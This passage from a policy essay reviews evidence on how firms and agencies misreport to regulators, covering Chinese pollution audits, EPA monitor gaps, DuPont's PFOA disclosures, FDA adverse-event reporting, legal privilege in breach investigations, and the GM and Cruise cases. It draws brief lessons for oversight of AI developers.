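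The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in waste water and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The board had the same powers over the plants under both sets of rules, and if anything, a dirty plant risked more from an accurate report when the board could believe it. This is good evidence that a state can keep its power to punish and still get much more accurate reports, at least when the person who writes them does not depend on the polluter.

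The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors working under the usual rules became more accurate after a surprise check on one of their clients. Both findings suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered in their own right. But all the results concern concentrations that a second technician could measure within a couple of weeks. It would be much harder to pay auditors for accuracy if they had to judge how likely a plant was to explode.

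Having an outside party assign the checker may not be enough to ensure accurate reports either. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, studies the firms assigned to run air monitoring stations in Chinese cities. Some cities gave other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors, and air pollution dropped around the time they signed those contracts.

### Cleaner air on monitoring days

A report can mislead even when every number in it is true. American states and counties measure fine dust to show the EPA that they meet national air-quality standards. Because measuring is expensive, the EPA lets many sites do it only one day in six, and it publishes the calendar in advance. Counties that fail the standards face stricter rules for their factories, and states can lose federal highway money.

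Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the five days in six without monitoring. Across 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on those days than on monitored days, a small gap that is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. But when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the level of the annual standard, the gap was over 7%.

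Several comparisons suggest that the weather or the satellite is unlikely to explain the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared, even though the official calendar continued. He also looked at more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which ran on the same six-day calendar but had no legal standard to meet, and found no gap there.

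That last comparison is the best evidence in this field that penalties, and not just weak checking, affect what an agency sees. The schedule was just as easy to exploit at these monitors, but nobody had a reason to. People did have a reason at the daily monitors, but there were no unmonitored days to exploit.

The gap came from cleaner air on monitored days, not from extra pollution on the rest. Zou could not observe who arranged this, but local governments may have used public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. That increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so if the whole gap was deliberate, local governments or factories must also have done other things.

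More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and Zou could not distinguish it from zero. He estimates that the EPA's arrangement saves about $12 million a year compared with daily measurement at roughly 600 sites. But even continuous monitors measure only the air around them. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* found that local governments in China responded to automated monitors by targeting pollution control at the areas near them.

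### Monitors that go quiet

State and local agencies run most of these monitors themselves, so they can also avoid a high reading by leaving a gap in the data. On 9 September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. A pollution monitor on the roof of a fire station in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment fault. Since the gap began three days before the lanes closed, a fault is quite plausible unless the operators knew about the closure in advance.

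Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked at the Jersey City monitor's longer record. Local governments issue alerts before days when they expect bad air quality. The monitor normally produced a reading on 88% of scheduled days, but over 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that rate fell by 28 percentage points on the day of the alert.

The EPA usually allows a monitor to miss a quarter of its readings and ignores the missing days. Suppose fine dust is at 12 micrograms per cubic metre on 80 days of a 90-day quarter and at 45 on the other ten. The average is 15.7, above the annual standard of 15 that applied during most of the study. If the monitor is off on those ten days, the remaining readings are all accurate, but their average is 12, and the record is still 89% complete.

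Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors across the country. About 68 would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% significance level, so the researchers compared each monitor's record with what it would have shown if the alerts had fallen on random dates, corrected for the number of tests, and inspected the results by eye. They found groups of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties already in violation were 64% more likely to be suspicious than other monitors in the same state, as one would expect if officials feared penalties.

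When Mu and colleagues told EPA officials about the gaps, the officials suggested that local agencies might be doing maintenance to prepare for a high-pollution day. This could explain some of the gaps, though it would be an odd time to switch a monitor off. The researchers also estimated the missing values using satellite data and neighbouring monitors. At the suspicious monitors, the missing days included more very polluted ones than the recorded days did, while at other monitors the two sets looked alike.

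The people who may have deliberately switched off these monitors worked for local governments, and companies may behave differently. But an AI developer that decides when to test its models is in a similar position. Officials who read the developer's summaries have no equivalent of satellite data to show what happened between tests.

### DuPont and PFOA

The misreporting in these studies was discovered because someone could measure the same thing again. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires much more judgment from American chemical companies, which must tell the EPA if they obtain information suggesting that a chemical poses a "substantial risk".

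DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it tested the blood of pregnant employees and found that PFOA had passed from a mother to her baby. A few years later it found PFOA in public drinking water near the plant. It reported neither finding to the EPA at the time. According to Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration*, the agency also complained that DuPont had not disclosed the results of studies on possible birth defects.

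The EPA learned about these findings from outsiders about twenty years later. Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had sued DuPont on behalf of a farmer whose cattle were dying, obtained internal documents through the lawsuit and sent copies to the agency in 2001. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign group, later petitioned the EPA to act. According to CSRwire's press release *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005), that petition alerted the agency.

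The EPA filed two complaints against DuPont in 2004, and the company settled on 14 December 2005. DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, according to a memorandum by the EPA's head of enforcement (Nakayama, 2005). The settlement covered eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e). In its announcement, the EPA said that four of the eight involved information it had obtained only after it began its case.

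The $10.25 million penalty was the largest civil administrative penalty in the EPA's history, but it was small for DuPont. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reports that the EPA could have fined the company up to $313 million, and that activists had wanted at least a year of Teflon profits, or about $200 million. The whole settlement equaled roughly one month of those profits. At 7% interest, DuPont could have covered the penalty by setting aside about $2 million in 1981.

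It is less clear that DuPont kept quiet because it feared the government. The law penalized failure to report, and a prompt report would not in itself have led to a fine. The company may have worried that the EPA would restrict PFOA, but the agency has rarely restricted chemicals already in use. Lawsuits and lost customers were probably a bigger danger. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 claims over PFOA. The case is therefore stronger evidence about the effects of weak checking than about fear of the government. The EPA had no routine way to learn what a company's own doctors and chemists had found, and DuPont withheld the information for two decades. It did not come forward even when the agency ran an amnesty in the 1990s for overdue reports of this kind.

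DuPont admitted no liability. A spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*. That may have been an excuse, but it is hard to disprove, because whether a measured amount of PFOA in tap water is a "substantial risk" depends on toxicology that was uncertain in the 1980s and on how cautious the person judging it is.

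California's deception category similarly requires AI developers to judge when an increase in risk is "material". An official cannot send a technician to measure that risk independently, so if she suspects that a developer has set the threshold too high, she would need its test results and internal messages, as the EPA needed DuPont's files.

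## Do drug and device makers report harms fully and on time?

DuPont could withhold its findings about PFOA partly because the law let the company judge what counted as a substantial risk. Drug companies have much less discretion. If a doctor tells a company that a patient died after taking its drug, and the label does not mention that danger, the company has 15 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if it believes something else killed the patient.

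The FDA can then restrict the drug or take it off the market. In this it resembles the Commerce Department more than the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies still send the FDA about nine in ten urgent reports on time, and they give it a much fuller account of their drug trials than they give doctors or investors. This suggests that companies don't always hold back from an authority with that kind of power. The late reports are a little more likely to involve a death, though.

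### Deadlines and definitions

The rule for drugs, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". Companies must report an event within 15 days if it is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, life-threatening events, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the label does not list it, or lists only a milder form. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. Companies include other events in periodic reports, which they file quarterly for three years after approval and then annually.

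The 15 days begin when the company first receives the information, so it cannot postpone the deadline with an internal review, as an AI developer in California might. The company must then investigate, and it has another 15 days to pass on anything new. It must keep its records, including raw data, for ten years. If it fails to report or to keep these records, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval.

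When an adverse event occurs in a study of a drug already on sale, the company must send the FDA a 15-day report only if it judges that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event.

According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, makers of medical devices have 30 calendar days to report a harm, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would probably cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. Device law therefore covers many near misses that California's AI law leaves out.

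### Reporting without admitting fault

According to Law Journal Newsletters (2013), the FDA recognised that companies would be reluctant to disclose adverse events for fear of prosecution or liability, so it added a disclaimer to its drug reporting rule. Under the disclaimer, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused or contributed to the event, and the company may deny that the report is such an admission. The device rule, as quoted in FindLaw's *When I submit a report, does the information in my report constitute an admission*, extends the same protection to the company's employees.

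The protection is narrow: it lets a company argue that it reported an event because the law required it to, not because it thought its product caused it, but it doesn't stop the FDA from restricting the product based on the report.

Many device makers add their own disclaimer to these reports. MD+DI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation* quotes typical wording, which states that submitting the report is not an admission that the product, the manufacturer, the distributor or the medical staff caused the event. Some companies also say that they had to file before they had complete information.

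This language is defensive, but it probably does little damage here because the company still has to supply the facts. A drug report must include the dose, the dates of treatment and the date the company heard about the event. It must also say whether the symptoms went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether they came back when the patient took it again. An FDA reviewer can use those facts to form her own view of the cause, even if the company denies responsibility. A disclaimer is more of a problem when a law requires only a short statement of what happened, because it may take up half the report.

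### Later reports when patients die

*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) measured how long drug companies took to pass on 1.6 million reports subject to the 15-day deadline, from January 2004 to June 2014. Companies sent 160,383 of these reports (9.9%) late, and 40,464 of the late reports involved a death.

The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* and Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, give figures that allow a comparison of fatal events with the rest:

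| Time taken to reach the FDA | Events involving a death | Other serious, unexpected events |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days or less | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| 16 to 90 days | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| More than 90 days | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The difference is small for any one report, but if companies had reported deaths as promptly as other events, about 8,000 fewer death reports would have been late over the ten and a half years.

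The true delays may be longer, because the researchers had to rely on companies' own dates and classifications. The FDA has sent some companies warning letters about both. A company that hears of a death on 1 March but records the date as 20 March will seem on time if it reports on 2 April. If it classifies a serious event as a minor one, the deadline does not apply.

Marinovic told Andrews that either the rules are unreasonable or the FDA enforces them weakly. Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the study, favoured the second explanation, noting that the FDA had not disciplined companies for missing the deadline. The agency could in theory have withdrawn their drugs, but a regulator will rarely take a useful medicine away from patients because of late paperwork. That makes it a bit surprising that companies were on time so often. They may have worried that the FDA would hear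 about an event from doctors or patients, who can report to it directly, although according to Andrews only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports in 2013 arrived that way.

### Late device reports come in batches

Device makers have twice as long to report as drug makers and are late more often. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, analysed 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, manufacturers sent 71% on time, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than six months. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Among the reports with usable dates, 16% were late.

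The pattern for deaths is different in these reports. Manufacturers were late with 1,004 of 13,587 reports of deaths, or about 7%, compared with 13% for injuries and 14% for malfunctions. Fear alone would not explain that, since a death is usually the worst thing a company has to report. But the comparison is rough, because manufacturers often list deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive, and the undated reports may be unevenly spread between the three groups. Manufacturers were late with 22.4% of reports about high-risk devices and 6.9% of reports about low-risk ones.

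Three of the 3,028 manufacturers in the data set, and 13 devices, accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. The late reports also tended to arrive all at once. In AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart said this suggested manufacturers were holding on to information, "maybe not in a nefarious way".

A spokesman for Becton Dickinson, whose infusion pumps were among the devices with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that after an FDA inspection in March 2020, the company reviewed two million service records going back to 2018 and reported the events it found. The company has an obvious interest in explaining its late reports this way, but such a review would produce the sort of batch that Everhart saw. If the explanation is true, the inspection led to more disclosure. Judging companies by how late their reports are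 can also mislead, because a company that searches its old records and reports what it finds will look worse than one that never searches.

Philips's reporting looks worse. In 2021 it recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators because foam inside them was breaking down. ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette found that it had collected thousands of adverse event reports before it notified the FDA.

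### Why are the reports late?

Checking a death takes time. Kenneth Getz, who studies drug development at Tufts University, told Reuters Health that verifying an event is labour-intensive and that companies should not put speed ahead of accuracy. Susan Alpert, who has worked at the FDA and in industry, said in the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Deadly Delays* (2016) that, in her experience, very few companies delay on purpose and most are held up by autopsy notes, hospital records and concerns about patients' privacy.

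That could easily explain why a report is three weeks late and why reports of deaths take longest. It is a weaker explanation for a report that is a year late. The FDA wants the raw information first and lets companies correct it later, so a company doesn't need the autopsy notes to send its first report. Uncertainty about the cause is also a weak excuse, because the drug rule doesn't require companies to decide what caused events that occur outside studies.

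Poor record-keeping explains the late device reports better than fear of the FDA does. Every manufacturer faces the same agency, so fear should make many of them late, but most of the late reports came from a few companies. However, those companies may have had the most to hide, since a firm with a badly faulty pump has more reason to fear the FDA than a firm without one.

Companies also have reason to fear lawsuits, particularly after a death, and to worry about their share price. Kim (2023), in *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health*, found that drug companies under more short-term pressure from investors were slower to recall drugs after adverse events, even when he compared companies working on the same drug. The FDA has the same powers over all these companies, so its powers alone can't explain the difference. But his working paper is about recalls, and a company may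 report an event promptly but recall the drug slowly.

Drug makers also have reason to fear the FDA. In 2010 it heavily restricted Avandia, a best-selling diabetes drug made by GlaxoSmithKline, after a study linked the drug to heart attacks and strokes. In 2013 it concluded that Avandia did not raise the risk of heart problems and lifted the special restrictions. A company that remembers this may hesitate to report an early, uncertain sign of harm. But GlaxoSmithKline itself paid $3 billion to settle charges over several drugs, including a charge that it had withheld safety data about Avandia.

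Reports speed up after the FDA issues a public warning. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* looked at reactions that were not yet known when three drugs went on sale. For the antibiotic telithromycin, the median time between the start of a reaction and a report to the FDA fell from 328 days before the agency's warning to 16 days after it. For the other two drugs, it fell by more than 60%. These times include the weeks or months before anyone connected the symptoms to the drug, and a warning helps doctors make that connection. Perhaps companies also had less to lose by reporting something the FDA already knew.

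The two large studies of delay can't distinguish between these motives, because they measure only the time between two dates, one of which comes from the company. A lost email or a lawyer's caution could cause the same delay. To isolate fear of the FDA, researchers would need to study a change in the FDA's powers that didn't affect lawsuits, or compare reports to the FDA with reports of the same event to an authority that couldn't restrict the product. After the first study, Karaca-Mandic, who worked on both, said her team had found out what was happening and was now trying to find out why, according to Schmidt's *Study finds drug manufacturers late in reporting adverse events*.

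Companies are also responsible for only part of the underreporting to the FDA. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which the median estimate was that 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. In the United States, reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients, and most of them have little to fear from the FDA.

### The reports that doctors could not see

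For about 20 years, the FDA let some device makers report injuries and malfunctions outside its main public database. Under the alternative summary reporting program, which began in 1997, a manufacturer could ask to send periodic summaries instead of individual reports, which saved paperwork on both sides. *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Brennan, 2019) explains that the FDA meant the program for well-known problems with particular devices and mostly excluded deaths from it.

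The FDA's hidden database of device injuries and malfunctions gave doctors a misleading picture of device safety. In 2016, the device maker Covidien reported 84 injuries and malfunctions in the public database and nearly 10,000 in the hidden one, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. The program covered 108 devices over its lifetime, including pacemaker leads and dental implants, and few officials even within the FDA knew about the hidden database. Outsiders could request the data under freedom of information law, but only if they knew about the program and were willing to wait.

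The FDA had been winding the program down since 2017. From that year, manufacturers had to file a companion report in the public database (Lenz, 2019, *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*). KFF Health News published its investigation in March 2019. By the end of June, the FDA had formally ended the program, citing transparency, and released 5.7 million of the hidden reports. It also reviewed the safety of surgical staplers and later regulated them more strictly. Manufacturers can still summarise less serious malfunctions every quarter, but those summaries are public, according to Medical Device Network.

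The FDA had invited the manufacturers to report in this way, so they had not deceived it. The reports mostly summarized familiar problems, which are easy to disclose, so the millions filed may be only weak evidence that companies are more forthcoming when the public can't read their reports. The reports were also less private than some companies may have expected. KFF Health News describes a patient's lawsuit as one example of the effects the records had after their release.

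### Antidepressant trials in two versions

Drug companies report their trial results to the FDA when they ask it to approve a drug, and to doctors in medical journals. Comparing the two versions shows how a company reports the same facts to a regulator that can keep its product off the market and to readers who can't.

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the FDA, and several colleagues made this comparison in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, from the FDA's files and looked for each one in the journals.

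| FDA's judgment of the trial | Number of trials | Published as favourable | Published as unfavourable | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Unfavourable or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Published articles presented 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, as favouring the drug, but the FDA knew that the true figure was 38 of 74, or 51%. The drugs' average measured benefit over a placebo was also 32% larger in the published articles than in the FDA's data.

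Companies can turn an unfavourable trial into a favourable article without inventing any numbers. Suppose a company tests a drug that does nothing. It plans to judge the drug by patients' depression scores after eight weeks, but also records nine other measures, such as sleep and anxiety. If each measure independently has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one of the ten will look good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real measures tend to move together, so the actual chance is lower. If sleep looks good, the company can write its article about sleep. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which added 31 trials of newer drugs to Turner's 74, found ten unfavourable trials whose articles looked favourable because they omitted or switched outcomes. Five more articles reported the disappointing result in the text but concluded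 in the abstract that the drug worked.

Leaving out patients who quit has a similar effect. If 100 people take a drug, 30 quit because it isn't helping, and 40 of the remaining 70 improve, the drug has helped 40% of those who took it and 57% of those who finished. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes a review of antidepressant studies in which regulators required companies to count every patient, but the published analyses mainly counted only those who completed the trial as planned.

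Fear of the FDA can't explain these omissions, because the FDA already had the unfavourable results. The companies presumably wanted doctors to prescribe their drugs, and journals may also have been less interested in publishing trials that found no effect.

Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Companies had published nearly half of the unfavourable trials as unfavourable, compared with about a tenth for the older drugs. By then American law required companies to register most trials publicly and post the results, which makes it harder to hide a trial.

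### Rejection letters and press releases

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a letter explaining why. For years it treated these letters as confidential, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's account. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Peter Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, compared 61 of them from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases.

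The letters contained 687 separate statements about what was wrong. Only 93 of these, or 14%, appeared in a press release. The company issued no press release for 11 letters, and for another 13 the press release matched nothing in the letter. Seven letters mentioned that more patients had died among those taking the drug, but only one of those companies told the public.

Companies disclosed even less about applications that the FDA refused to review because they were incomplete or deficient. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers 103 refusals. Companies disclosed 16 of them, and 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave.

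Some companies also leave harms they have reported to the FDA out of documents for investors. Andrews describes the case of Acthar, an expensive drug for a rare disorder that causes spasms in infants. Its maker, Questcor, passed reports of children's deaths to the FDA but did not mention the deaths as a risk in its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 rejection letters for drugs and other products that it had later approved. It released 89 more that September, including letters about products it had not approved, and said it would publish future letters soon after sending them. Companies that issue reassuring press releases about a rejection can now expect journalists to compare them with the letter. The policy shouldn't make companies much less open with the FDA, because the agency wrote the letters itself and companies still have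 to submit their trial data to get a drug approved.

### How the FDA gets the fuller version

Drug companies tell the FDA more than they tell doctors or journal editors, even though the FDA can do them more damage. This is largely because a company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and the FDA won't approve it without the data. The agency therefore doesn't have to threaten a fine to get the data.

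Companies must also register any trial they intend to use to support an application with the FDA in advance, so the FDA knows that the trial exists and which result the company promised to measure. If a company tested a drug in six trials and submitted five, the reviewer would ask for the sixth. This makes the FDA unusually close to the well-informed reader in Milgrom's model, from whom companies hide nothing.

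She can also redo the company's analysis, which matters because the labels in a summary can hide serious harms. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes cases in which suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts by people taking antidepressants were recorded as "emotional lability" or as treatment failures. A reader can discover this only from individual patients' records, and officials who receive a summary of an AI developer's tests have no comparable records to check.

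The public still may not see everything the FDA sees. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* drew on data requested from the FDA on six antidepressants, but the files the agency released lacked key results for nine trials in which the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo.

The FDA is also much better placed to learn of a drug's dangers before it approves the drug than afterwards. Once the drug is on sale, the company no longer needs a decision from the agency, and it may learn of dangers from sources the agency doesn't know about. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* lists several cases. The maker of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in surgery, failed to mention its own safety database at a meeting of the FDA's outside advisers. Three other manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to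 tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs.

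## How does legal advice change what is written down?

Drug companies must keep their raw data on side effects for ten years, so the FDA can check their reports against it. Many other companies can choose how much to write down when they investigate a failure, and they often let lawyers decide. After a cyberattack, American lawyers often tell the investigators not to write a final report. The lawyers mainly fear private lawsuits, but their advice also means there is no report for a regulator to obtain.

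### How a breach investigation becomes privileged

American law lets a company withhold two kinds of material from its opponents in court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents that the company or its lawyers prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Both can extend to outside experts who help the lawyers. However, attorney-client privilege does not cover the underlying facts. If hackers got in through a weak password, the company must answer an opponent's questions about the password, but it may still be able to withhold an expert's memo telling its lawyers that the password was careless.

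A company would investigate a breach even if nobody could sue it, so to keep the findings privileged it has to persuade a judge that the investigation served a legal purpose. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes the usual arrangement. The company calls a law firm, often because its insurer's emergency number goes straight to one. The company and the law firm then sign a joint contract with forensic investigators, which says the investigators work at the lawyers' direction. The investigators report to the lawyers, who pass the findings to as few people as possible.

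In 2019 a hacker stole personal data about 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant. Mandiant wrote a full report covering the timeline, the defences that had failed and the repairs it recommended. Debevoise shared the report with the bank's legal department, its directors and some technical employees.

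Capital One's customers sued over its 2019 data breach, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report on the breach. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for nearly identical work, and it could not show that the report would have looked much different without a lawsuit. The court also treated the report's wide circulation, including to technical staff, as evidence that it served a business purpose.

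### What investigators no longer write

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including 23 lawyers as well as forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. None of the lawyers always encouraged a written final report, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. One lawyer said that about three-quarters of their cases led to a written report before the Capital One ruling, and at most a quarter did afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than one time in twenty, because it would have to list all of the client's "screw ups".

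Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's defences had been good. One said some findings were so bad you would not want them in writing. Anyone who studied the written reports to learn why breaches happen would therefore see too few of the worst failures.

Lawyers also edited the reports that investigators did write. One asked for reports without adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable.

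Recommendations were especially likely to be left out of written reports. One lawyer gave the example of a company that makes only three of the nine repairs an investigator suggests. If hackers later exploit one of the other six weaknesses, a plaintiff can show that the company ignored its own expert. A long list of repairs can also make a judge think the investigation served business needs. Many lawyers said a spoken briefing was enough, but an investigator pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses that a company needs to block. Without a document, the company's technical staff also find it harder to persuade managers to pay for repairs.

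Most of the lawyers limited important discussions to a small group of decision-makers. The employees who knew the network best might join a call to answer a question and then have to leave.

These interviews cannot show how common each practice is, and Schwarcz and colleagues did not interview companies' own general counsel. Fear also does not fully explain what the lawyers did, because most breaches never lead to a lawsuit and few lawsuits get far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that law firms specialising in breaches stress privilege partly because it keeps them in charge of the work.

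Companies also continue to commission security tests before any breach, although they can rarely keep the results privileged. Lawyers sometimes soften those results, but most interviewees thought companies gained far more from preventing attacks than they risked in court. This counts against the simple theory that companies avoid looking for problems. They seem willing to create a damaging record when they need the information to protect themselves.

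### What regulators can still get

Lawyers treated agencies differently. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission because the client had to deal with it on other matters. But many thought it was not worth complying with the Federal Trade Commission because they expected it either to lack the staff to bring a case or to punish the company no matter how much it cooperated. A state insurance regulator usually got what it asked for because it could threaten to revoke an insurer's licence.

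Companies sometimes tell more to an agency that has more leverage over them, as long as it can punish them for refusing. Some lawyers commissioned a written report because their client's regulators would want to see one.

A company may also withhold information from an agency it does not fear, because that agency can pass the information on. One lawyer said the Federal Trade Commission often asks for everything a company has given to other parts of government. Courts disagree about whether a company that shows a privileged document to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs. Many lawyers therefore give officials only spoken answers. One regulator now asks for a written report only half-heartedly, because there usually isn't one.

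### General Motors and the word "defect"

In January 2008 General Motors (GM) trained some of its engineers in how to write about faults. The slides are an exhibit to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), a settlement between GM and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. They list dozens of "judgment words" to avoid. Some are lurid, such as "deathtrap", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". But the list also includes "defect", "failure", "dangerous", "serious" and "safety". GM suggested some replacements:

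| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10 mm |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect, defective | Does not perform to design |

"Broke and separated 10 mm" is more informative than "failed", but "does not perform to design" is vaguer than "defect" because it could describe anything from a squeaky glovebox to a car that switches itself off on the motorway. GM also objected to the language in 34% of the safety comments employees had made about their company cars over ten weeks. Its examples of unhelpful comments included "Dangerous ... almost caused accident", which needs more detail but does report a near miss.

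By law, a carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. An engineer who wrote "safety defect" in a memo might therefore have created evidence that the five days had begun.

The settlement concerned an ignition switch that could slip out of position during driving, cutting engine power and sometimes preventing the airbags from inflating. Barajas (2014), in *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects*, reported that the defect had by then been linked to 13 deaths and that GM had known about it for more than ten years. NHTSA had reviewed data in 2007 and 2010 on airbags that failed to inflate, but the U.S. Department of Transportation said the agency did not have enough data to open a formal investigation. GM admitted that it had reported the defect late and paid the maximum penalty of $35 million.

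In remarks on the settlement, NHTSA (2014) criticised the training for discouraging words that engineers need. The consent order does not claim that the training caused the delay, and these slides came from a session about car interiors. But Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in June 2014 that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want notes taken.

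The slides appeal to several fears. They tell engineers to imagine their words in a newspaper or on television, and show headlines about recalls and NHTSA investigations. They also quote a DaimlerChrysler manager's memo that opposing lawyers had used at a trial. The manager worried that a survey NHTSA wanted would give "product liability credence" to a theory that the company had long ignored. We cannot say which fear mattered most, partly because a recall involves all of them. NHTSA can order a recall, and a recall makes news and helps plaintiffs.

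NHTSA required GM to disavow this kind of advice in its training. It also forbade GM to delay a recall decision until it had found the exact cause. An engineer who is allowed to write down only proven facts has a reason to wait, so the second requirement may matter as much as the first.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a self-driving taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by GM. The taxi ran her over and stopped. Then it tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

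Many people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began meeting officials. Cruise staff showed or tried to show them a video of the whole accident, but a poor internet connection interfered in several of the meetings. The staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left it out, and so misled by omission, as Avaya's account of its data breach did.

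Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what went wrong, and published the firm's report in January 2024. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their taxi for the first collision, so they stressed the human driver's part and said too little about what the taxi did next. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's staff had set out to deceive officials.

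According to that account, Cruise was not candid mainly because it feared publicity. Its adversarial attitude suggests that it also feared the state, since it could not carry passengers without state permits. But hiding a fact that officials might soon see on video was a poor way to protect those permits. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger of its vehicles and its misrepresentation of safety information.

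Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024 over its incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Cruise kept to the terms. Losing its permits did Cruise far more harm than these payments.

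There is little sign that cautious legal advice led Cruise to omit the dragging from its written report. Cruise's lawyers were among those who knew about it, and a careful lawyer would have compared the report with the video. Quinn Emanuel's report also shows that a law firm can put very unflattering findings in writing, at least when the client needs to win back its regulators' trust.

### Meta's research on children

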